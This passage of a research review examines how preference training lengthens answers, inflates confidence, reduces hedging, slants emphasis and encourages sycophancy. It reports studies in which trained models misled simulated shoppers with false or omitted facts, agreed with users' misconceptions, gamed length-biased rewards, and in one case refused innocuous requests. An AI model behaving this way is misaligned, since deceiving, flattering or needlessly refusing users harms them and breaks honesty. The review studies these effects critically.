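Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions on each comparison during training to see how a slight bias toward longer answers in the data becomes a strong preference. On most comparisons, the predictions stayed close to 50/50. Confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and most of the confident mistakes were on comparisons where people had preferred the shorter one. Length was apparently the easiest pattern to learn. Reward models almost twice the size were only slightly more accurate.

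Preference training can favour longer answers even when raters can check accuracy, which complicates the claim that it mostly changes what they cannot check. A rater may correctly prefer an answer because it is accurate, but if that answer is also longer, a small reward model that can't tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones will learn only to favour length.

### Does length grow most where checking is hardest?

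Length by itself persuades raters only when they cannot check the extra text, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with longer explanations. A programmer who runs the code, or a reader who knows the subject, may confirm that the extra detail is useful.

Stack had the smallest share of gain from length, but this doesn't settle the comparison claim because it has two possible explanations. It could be because people who vote on technical answers can often try them out, or because Stack answers were already close to the 256-token limit before training and had little room to grow.

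The other two datasets fit the claim less well. RLCD had no raters, so a failure to check cannot explain its 73% share for length. WebGPT had the largest share, even though its raters could read passages quoted from sources, which should have made checking easier. Three datasets that differ in subject, origin and answer length can't settle the comparison claim, but they give it little support. WebGPT and RLCD support the share claim only to the extent that the added text was worth less than it seemed.

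Training pushes answer length in whichever direction the reward favours. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of how harmless two replies were, its scores fell slightly as length rose (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO did not lengthen the answers. This may be because refusals are usually short.

### From a few extra tokens to twice the length

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model. For *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summarization data, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as both the preferred and the rejected ones, well outside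 the range of the data.

The covariance result helps explain how such a small difference can have such a large effect. Answers to the same question vary a lot in length, so even a small reward per token can push training strongly toward longer ones. Park and colleagues add that the learned preference changes outside the original data. They calculated the score that DPO implicitly gives each answer, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ up to a constant. Length had little or no relationship with this score on the original data, but it explained 30 to 46% of the variance on the trained models' own answers.

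Some of that relationship follows from how the implicit score is calculated, which is as a sum over the answer's tokens. When the trained model writes the answer itself, each term is zero or positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher totals even if training never favoured length, so the 30 to 46% figure is best read as an upper estimate of what a preference for length explains.

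Standard DPO almost doubled the length of the answers and reached its best win rate, as judged by GPT-4, within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. After that, length and distance from the base policy kept growing, but the win rate did not. When training penalized length, the win rate improved steadily and finished higher, and the answers were about half as long. Evidently the model could learn other qualities from the comparisons, but it learned length faster.

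### Training formulas that favour long answers

Answers can also get longer because of how an algorithm distributes the reward, regardless of what raters prefer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues, with a proof, that DPO's objective is sensitive to length. A modified version produced answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's and performed better.

A clearer case involves no rater at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). GRPO then compares each mark $r_i$ with the rest of the group and spreads the result evenly over the answer's tokens:

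$$\text{push per token} = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. If one answer in a group of four is right, it gets +1.73 in total and each wrong answer gets −0.58, with each total divided evenly among the answer's tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens is therefore pushed down by 0.0058 per token, while one of 400 tokens is pushed down by only 0.0014. The formula thus favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right.

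Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues looked for this effect in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to combine given numbers to reach a target number. Under GRPO, right answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The same happened with ordinary fine-tuning used to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. When they trained on right answers alone, both kinds stayed at a similar length.

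They conclude that developers have mistaken a side effect of the formula for a sign of better reasoning. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one small model and one type of puzzle. The model trained with GRPO also solved 71% of the test puzzles, compared with 54% for the model trained only on right answers. The puzzles that the better model still gets wrong are likely to be harder, and harder puzzles may draw longer attempts, which could account for part of the difference.

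GRPO's formula can't explain Singhal and colleagues' results, because they used PPO, and the same procedure didn't change answer length when the reward was for harmlessness. But many current models go through a preference stage and then a stage with program-checked rewards. If such a model writes longer answers than its base policy did, the raters' preferences may not have contributed to the increase. Samineni and colleagues note that a variant called Dr. GRPO already removes the division by length.

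### How much length changes the rankings

Length also affects the rankings that developers use to choose between models, so developers have a reason to keep a training method that lengthens answers. In AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own baseline answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its baseline answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

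To correct for this, they fitted a model of the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the general strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, and the last term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The middle term is the effect of length, based on the difference $\ell_m - \ell_b$ divided by its standard deviation $s$. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from more length. Setting the middle term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

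After the correction, the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo won 51.6% of the time and the concise version won 41.9%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, so they may have left out something worth including. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places in the ranking, while three open models near the top dropped eight places each. Dubois and colleagues report that open models trained with RLHF fell the most.

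The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the increase could be due to chance. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, but AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them.

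Visitors to Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers. LMSYS, which ran the site, added length and formatting to its Bradley-Terry model in *Does style matter?* (2024). Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. This means that when two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer on the site's scale of relative length wins about 56% of the time. That advantage is small in a single vote but large enough to reorder models with similar scores. With length alone controlled, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 15th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 8th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

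None of these corrections can distinguish padding from useful detail. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. If good models tend to explain more, controlling for length underestimates how good they are.

### Length in more recent models

People still tended to prefer longer answers in 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes that people cast during their own conversations with chatbots. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Two thousand tokens is more than a thousand words, so the answers in these pairs probably differed in much besides length. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

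The same users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that something it didn't measure may explain the pattern.

These votes compare answers that differ in many ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate length by having GPT-4o write plain and wordy versions of answers to 100 questions. They then tested four open reward models and three model judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all seven, the wordy version was preferred 60.1% of the time. Length was among the features on which the model judges' choices differed most from the majority verdict of human raters. However, the rewriting did not isolate length perfectly. In the paper's own example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes wordier but also gains a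 recommendation of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

The length of current models' answers is a separate question. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as the name of the largest planet or a one-line command. For each model, they counted the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer, took the median for each of three types of prompt and averaged the medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the early ChatGPT era, had the lowest excess, at 23 characters. GPT-4 had 51, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, had 87.

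Newer models tended to be wordier, but the trend was weak. The correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21 across 57 models, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The type of prompt made a big difference. GPT-5 added 8.5 characters to factual answers, less than any other model. GPT-5.2 added 190 characters when the prompt was empty or unclear, although a short request for clarification would have been enough.

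Borisov and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results can't show what caused the extra text. The results do show that preference training doesn't always make a model long-winded, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human preferences too.

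## Does training make answers more confident and less hedged?

A language model asked for the capital of Mauritania can show confidence in three ways that people often confuse. It gives the answer "Nouakchott" an internal probability, which researchers can calculate from the numbers it produces when choosing each token. If asked, it can state its confidence, for example as "90%" or "high". It can also hedge with words such as "I think" or "maybe", or leave them out. Raters comparing ordinary answers see the wording but not the internal probability, and they see a stated confidence only if the prompt asks for one.

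Training can change one of these without changing the others. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside language models that reliably tracks whether an answer is right, but is almost unrelated to the signal for stated confidence. A model can therefore have good internal information about its own errors and still give 95% as its confidence in nearly every answer.

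### What calibration means

A language model is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a weather forecaster whose predictions of a 70% chance of rain are followed by rain about 70% of the time. GPT-4 came close to this on medical exam questions. When it gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

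Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They sort $N$ answers into bands $B_m$ by confidence, and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 answers with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the 60 right (75%) and 24 of the 40 right (60%). Its confidence is 15 points too high on the first group and exact on the second. The first group makes up 0.6 of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

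A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence informative. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its users can't tell from this which answers to doubt.

One answer can't show whether a model's confidence is justified, even to a rater who looks up the truth, because a calibrated model should get one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong. Over 60 such answers, a calibrated model would get about 54 right, and would get 45 or fewer less than once in a thousand tries, so a score that low would suggest overconfidence. This check requires an answer key and many answers, so a rater who judges one question at a time without knowing the answer can't make it.

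Raters who know the answers can teach a model when to be confident. Suppose they score a confident version of an answer 1 point higher than a hedged version if the answer is right, and 2 points lower if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, confidence changes the expected score by $p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right and give every confident version an extra half point, confidence raises the score on every question.

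### How raters and reward models treat hedges

Raters seem to slightly dislike hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's dialogues. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters favoured plain statements over both.

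A plain statement sounds confident even without emphatic wording. Zhou and colleagues showed people the start of an answer to a hard trivia question. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the wording was plain or emphatic, and about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

The counts from the preference data don't control for accuracy, so part of the raters' apparent dislike of hedging could be a dislike of wrong answers. In a separate test of nine language models, Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53% of the time.

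A reward model trained on these datasets distinguished much more sharply between the wordings, giving plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording means the plain version should win 99.7% of comparisons. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a small tendency in the data, much as reward models do with length. However, it scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

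Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones on complete answers, with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would score an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and an unhedged wrong one. All five scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

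Reward models also favour high stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. In some newer reward models, the preferred level of confidence tracks correctness to a degree. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether it had identified the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the highest-ranked reward model and close to zero for the oldest.

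All the model judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), including GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, as did the language models that graded job interviews.

### Wording and stated confidence after training

These preferences should make a trained model hedge less, and older models fit the prediction. Zhou and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-3 multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that asked the model to express how certain it was. The base and instruction-tuned versions used hedges more often than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used emphatic phrases more often. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal, but its chat versions had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the smallest of them still hedged more than it emphasized.

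The evidence on stated confidence is less clear. Leng and colleagues asked public models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and compared versions from before and after preference training. The trained models gave high scores to almost everything, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO. They describe standard PPO as harming calibration, but it lowered this model's calibration error in 9 of 12 tests. On Mistral-7B's direct answers, it raised or lowered the error by less than 0.02.

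On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, not because it became less confident. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average stated confidence must have risen from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

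Standard PPO did little to train stated confidence directly, because the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score. When Leng and colleagues added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, calibration error was higher after training than before in 9 of the 12 tests. On direct answers to common-sense questions, average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% by the same calculation. The scores also no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

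They then adjusted the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. This cut the calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.22 to 0.12 with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjustment needed no new labels because the existing choices carried some information about which answers deserved confidence.

Preference training does not always change stated confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found no change after ordinary preference training, even though it used one of the reward models that penalize hedges. The starting model had already been post-trained, so it may have had little room to become more confident.

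High stated confidence is still common in more recent models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small models from 2025, to judge humour and emotion in text and state their confidence. On two of the tasks, their calibration errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. Most of the statistical corrections it tested cut these errors to about 0.03 or less. On the humour task, though, the corrected confidence was calibrated but gave users very little information. Its average squared error was about 0.235, and stating 50% every time would score 0.25.

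### Internal probability after training

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers generally become less reliable after post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers against its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured stated confidence as well. The table gives the average calibration error across the six:

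| Measure of confidence | Base model | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

All three measures got worse, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Stated percentages were already poor in the base models, and post-training made them worse. The errors in the last two rows are large partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately. Three of the four were wrong, so a model that was certain of every option would have an error of 0.75.

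The models were also more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer from a user. When they stated their confidence in words, the difference averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the increase in the first row remained without the chat format, so the format alone does not explain it.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five open models about 22,000 trivia questions and counted the confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Each base model made between 38 and 104 of these errors. After post-training, each made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

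Those multiples overstate how much less reliable the confident answers became, because the models also became confident about many more answers, right and wrong. Among answers given with more than 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from between 2.6 and 3.9% to between 10.5 and 25.6%. For a calibrated model, that share should stay below 5%. Overall accuracy also fell by about 8 to 11 points, unlike in the multiple-choice tests.

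Averaging over tokens can also hide doubt. In a 30-token answer where the one crucial word has a probability of 30% and every other token is nearly certain, the average is still about 96%. Post-trained models that answer in full sentences may therefore look more confident than they are. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by giving three of the post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common in the post-trained models.

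A model's internal probabilities can still be useful after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a reasoning model's confidence after this training was a weak guide early in its reasoning, but still helped to pick out good answers once the reasoning was complete.

### Training can also add caution

Preference training can add hedges as well as remove them. The GPT-4 Technical Report says that a model can become too cautious after RLHF, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging", and that unclear instructions to raters can cause such problems. An early version of GPT-4, for instance, refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI added a reward based on a written rubric for when to refuse, and a later version gave a warning about smoking and then listed several places to buy them.

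A model can include such a warning even when it is sure that an airport shop sells cheap cigarettes. A count of cautious phrases can therefore rise along with internal probability and stated confidence, so researchers need to separate disclaimers from doubts about whether an answer is right.

Training can also lower stated confidence directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalized confident errors. Afterward, the model expressed low confidence in most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used DPO to match stated confidence to internal probability, but overshot with two of its three models. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave confidence values of 40 to 50% on most questions after training.

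Rewards of this kind, like those for other features, can be limited by too little variation in the model's answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence stayed bunched around a few values throughout training, even when the reward penalized miscalibration. When supervised fine-tuning first spread out these values, all five reinforcement learning methods tested produced better calibration.

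### Overconfidence without rater errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that overconfident errors persist because of how developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who select models by their test scores will therefore favour models that guess, even if every grade is correct.

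They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points, so a model that is 70% sure expects to lose 2 points by answering and should say that it doesn't know.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that were impossible to solve because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer these problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored that rate, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

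This explanation accounts for guessing better than for reduced hedging. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer even when it is hedged, as in "I think it's Nouakchott", so it rewards answering but not sounding sure.

Preference optimization can also distort internal probability when every label is correct. Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions with two options, A and B. It gives A a probability of 60%, and A is right on 60% of the questions, so the model is calibrated. A perfect rater prefers A on 60% of the questions and B on the rest. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then put A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, and preference optimization multiplies the original odds by $e^{\beta r}$. For any starting probability $p$ of this kind, the result is

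$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1+\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the probability the model gives A rises from 60% to 69%, and at $\beta = 20$ it exceeds 99.9%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers doesn't inflate this probability, because its loss is lowest when the model gives A exactly 60%.

Experiments that separate the training stages are consistent with this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a base model with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning alone and by fine-tuning followed by DPO, and found that only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different methods on the same data. For DPO on classification tasks, the preferred answers were the correct labels and the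 rejected answers were random wrong labels, so rater mistakes played no part. Supervised fine-tuning produced good calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO runs used the equivalent of $\beta = 20$, although real training may stop well short of the optimum in the formula.

Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through successive training stages. Confident errors increased through supervised fine-tuning and DPO and were most common after reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards. Raters cannot have caused the increase at that last stage, because programs checked the answers.

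### Which explanation predicts which pattern?

The explanations differ in what they predict and in what should remove the effect:

| Explanation | Expected change | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and reward models mark down hedges | Fewer hedges, and higher stated confidence when prompts ask for it | Raters who know the answers, or instructions that reward justified caution |
| Optimization concentrates probability on the answer that scores best | Higher internal probability, even with perfect labels | Weaker pressure, or a loss that rewards calibrated probabilities |
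| Tests give no credit for "I don't know" | More guesses and fewer refusals to answer | Credit for abstaining, or penalties for errors |

The reversal in GPT-3's wording fits the explanation based on raters. So does the jump in stated confidence once Leng and colleagues' training prompts included requests to state confidence. The experiments with correct labels fit the explanation based on optimization, and the results on unanswerable mathematics problems fit the one based on tests. More than one of these causes can operate in the same model.

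Only the explanation based on raters bears directly on whether training favours persuasive cues. Raters can't see a model's internal probabilities, so the fact that these become less reliable doesn't show that raters rewarded confidence. Hedging less can also be appropriate if the model has become more accurate. To test the comparison claim, researchers would have to train on the same pairs of answers twice, giving raters an answer key only once, and see whether the model kept more hedges on the questions it tends to get wrong when raters had the key. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward model comes closest to this test, but it linked confidence to the answers raters had chosen, which were not always right.

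## Do framing and choice of emphasis change?

A rater with an answer key can catch a confident error, but the key is no help when every sentence is true and the answer as a whole still misleads. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug for five years while another 1,000 take a placebo, with these results:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 10 | 20 |
| Cases of serious bleeding | 20 | 10 |
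| Deaths from any cause | 30 | 30 |

A language model could summarize the trial in two ways.

Summary A: "The drug halves the risk of a heart attack. A small number of patients had serious bleeding."

Summary B: "The drug doubles the risk of serious bleeding. Slightly fewer patients had a heart attack."

All four sentences are true, but most readers would be keener to take the drug after reading summary A. A rater who checks each sentence against the trial will find no error in either summary. They need the counts to see that the drug prevents ten heart attacks per 1,000 people and causes ten cases of serious bleeding. To decide which fact should come first, they also need to know about the patient, such as whether the patient has had a serious bleed before. For a rater without the table, "halves the risk" is a persuasive cue and the missing death count is an unseen property. Neither summary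 mentions that the same number of people died in both groups, so a rater who only compares A with B won't notice the omission.

### Measuring emphasis when the facts are fixed

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how language models present a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios describes a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and supplies six facts, three in favour and three against. The model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wants a particular decision. The second set of instructions states the institution's goal but not how to pursue it.

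The researchers then compare the two summaries in five ways: which facts appear, how much text each side gets, which facts come first, whether numbers survive, and whether the wording favours the goal. They define emphasis as

$$\frac{T^+ - T^-}{T^+ + T^-}$$

where $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the amounts of text spent on favourable and unfavourable facts. If the goal is to sell the drug, summary A spends nine words on the favourable fact and eight on the unfavourable one, which gives 0.06. Summary B scores −0.07. By this measure the two summaries are almost the same, although they leave opposite impressions. The measures of order and wording would separate them.

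Across 12 model configurations, the institution's goal hardly changed which facts appeared. Even in the model with the largest shift, the gap between favourable and unfavourable coverage widened by only about one fact in every 11 scenarios. Order changed more, with the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rising by 4 to 17 percentage points. The wording scores, which run from −1 to 1, rose by 0.15 to 0.30. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not change which facts it selected and barely changed how much space it gave them, but its wording score rose by 0.20.

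Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had little reason to leave any out. The wording scores came from a model judge that knew the institution's goal, which may have made it more likely to see a slant. The experiment shows that models can slant a summary without changing the facts, but it doesn't show whether preference training makes them do so, because the pressure came from an instruction.

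### True statements that mislead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did compare models before and after preference training. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. They looked for four forms of it:

- Paltering: true statements that mislead by leaving out something important.
- Weasel words: vague qualifiers such as "many experts say".
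- Empty rhetoric: fluent language with no substance.
- Unverified claims: confident assertions without evidence.

Their main test used a simulated online shop. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

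In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the model named the two products that had one and recommended the cheaper one. After training, it recommended a third product, saying it "may meet your requirement" and praising its price and bagless design. It didn't mention that the shop's data listed no filter type for this product, or that the other two had the right filter. It also said without evidence that the product was popular with customers, so even the paper's own example of paltering includes an unsupported claim.

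OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini labelled the answers. Liang and colleagues report these increases after training, for the shop and for two broader tests:

| | Online shop | Advice from 100 kinds of assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

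Meanwhile, the share of shop answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

Much of the change in the shop was plain falsehood. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 claimed that it had the feature in 68% of answers, up from 12%. When Llama 3 had no information about the feature, the share rose from 21% to 85%. The researchers calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's internal probability that a claim is true and whether it makes the claim. The index rose by 0.285, which means the model's claims had become less strongly correlated with its internal probabilities.

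Omissions also seemed to do customers more harm after training. The researchers fitted a regression that used the four labels to predict how well the chosen product served the customer. With the other labels held fixed, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in this measure before training and 0.89 after. Unverified claims were associated with a drop of a little over half a point both times, and empty rhetoric had no clear association with the measure. These are correlations, though, and o3-mini may have been more likely to label an answer as paltering if that answer steered the customer toward an obviously bad choice.

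To check the labels, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people and had ten of them judge each of 30 conversations for each form. Agreement on paltering was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and o3-mini matched the majority on 70% of the conversations. The low agreement is unsurprising because participants saw only the question and the answer, so they could not know what the assistant had left out. In a second study, 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning first, and 92% of their judgements on paltering agreed with o3-mini's. The researchers acknowledge that reading the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

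The shop results fit the share claim in a setting where customers can check almost nothing except the price. They are not a test of the comparison claim, because the paper has no version of the training in which customers could see the features.

### Summaries that lose their feeling

Preference training may also flatten the tone of summaries. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The trained version would give only the facts of a situation that an earlier version might call "deeply concerning". The variance of the summaries' sentiment scores fell by 30 to 40% after PPO and by 25 to 30% after DPO. Three annotators who read 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained versions more neutral.

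Krasitskii and colleagues mostly blame the KL penalty for the fall in variance, but their results make that explanation doubtful. The variance fell furthest when the penalty was strongest, from 0.210 before training to 0.073. A stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point, so the variance should have fallen least. Until someone explains or replicates this pattern, the study is weak evidence about what training does to tone.

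### What raters reward when users state a view

Researchers have studied sycophancy much more than emphasis. Sycophancy is easier to detect, because a rater who knows the facts can see when an answer agrees with a false statement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for features that predict raters' choices. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression on these features predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured answers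 that GPT-4 judged more truthful, but GPT-4 may have found those answers convincing for the same reasons the raters did.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions that varied in how hard they were to recognize as false. For each, they wrote one answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

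These results suggest that raters reward agreement more often when it's harder to check, as the comparison claim requires. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2 thought each misconception was to be true, which may differ from what people find hard. They also selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates, so it was more persuasive than a typical answer.

The evidence on whether training increases agreement with users is mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on arguments to whether the user liked them, and it repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem more often. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model made the poem mistakes less common in an earlier Claude model. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

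The feedback result comes closest to showing a change in emphasis. An essay usually has both strengths and weaknesses, so a model can please the writer by focusing on the strengths without saying anything false. But GPT-4 judged only whether the feedback was more positive overall, so the measure also counts undeserved praise.

### When agreement is appropriate

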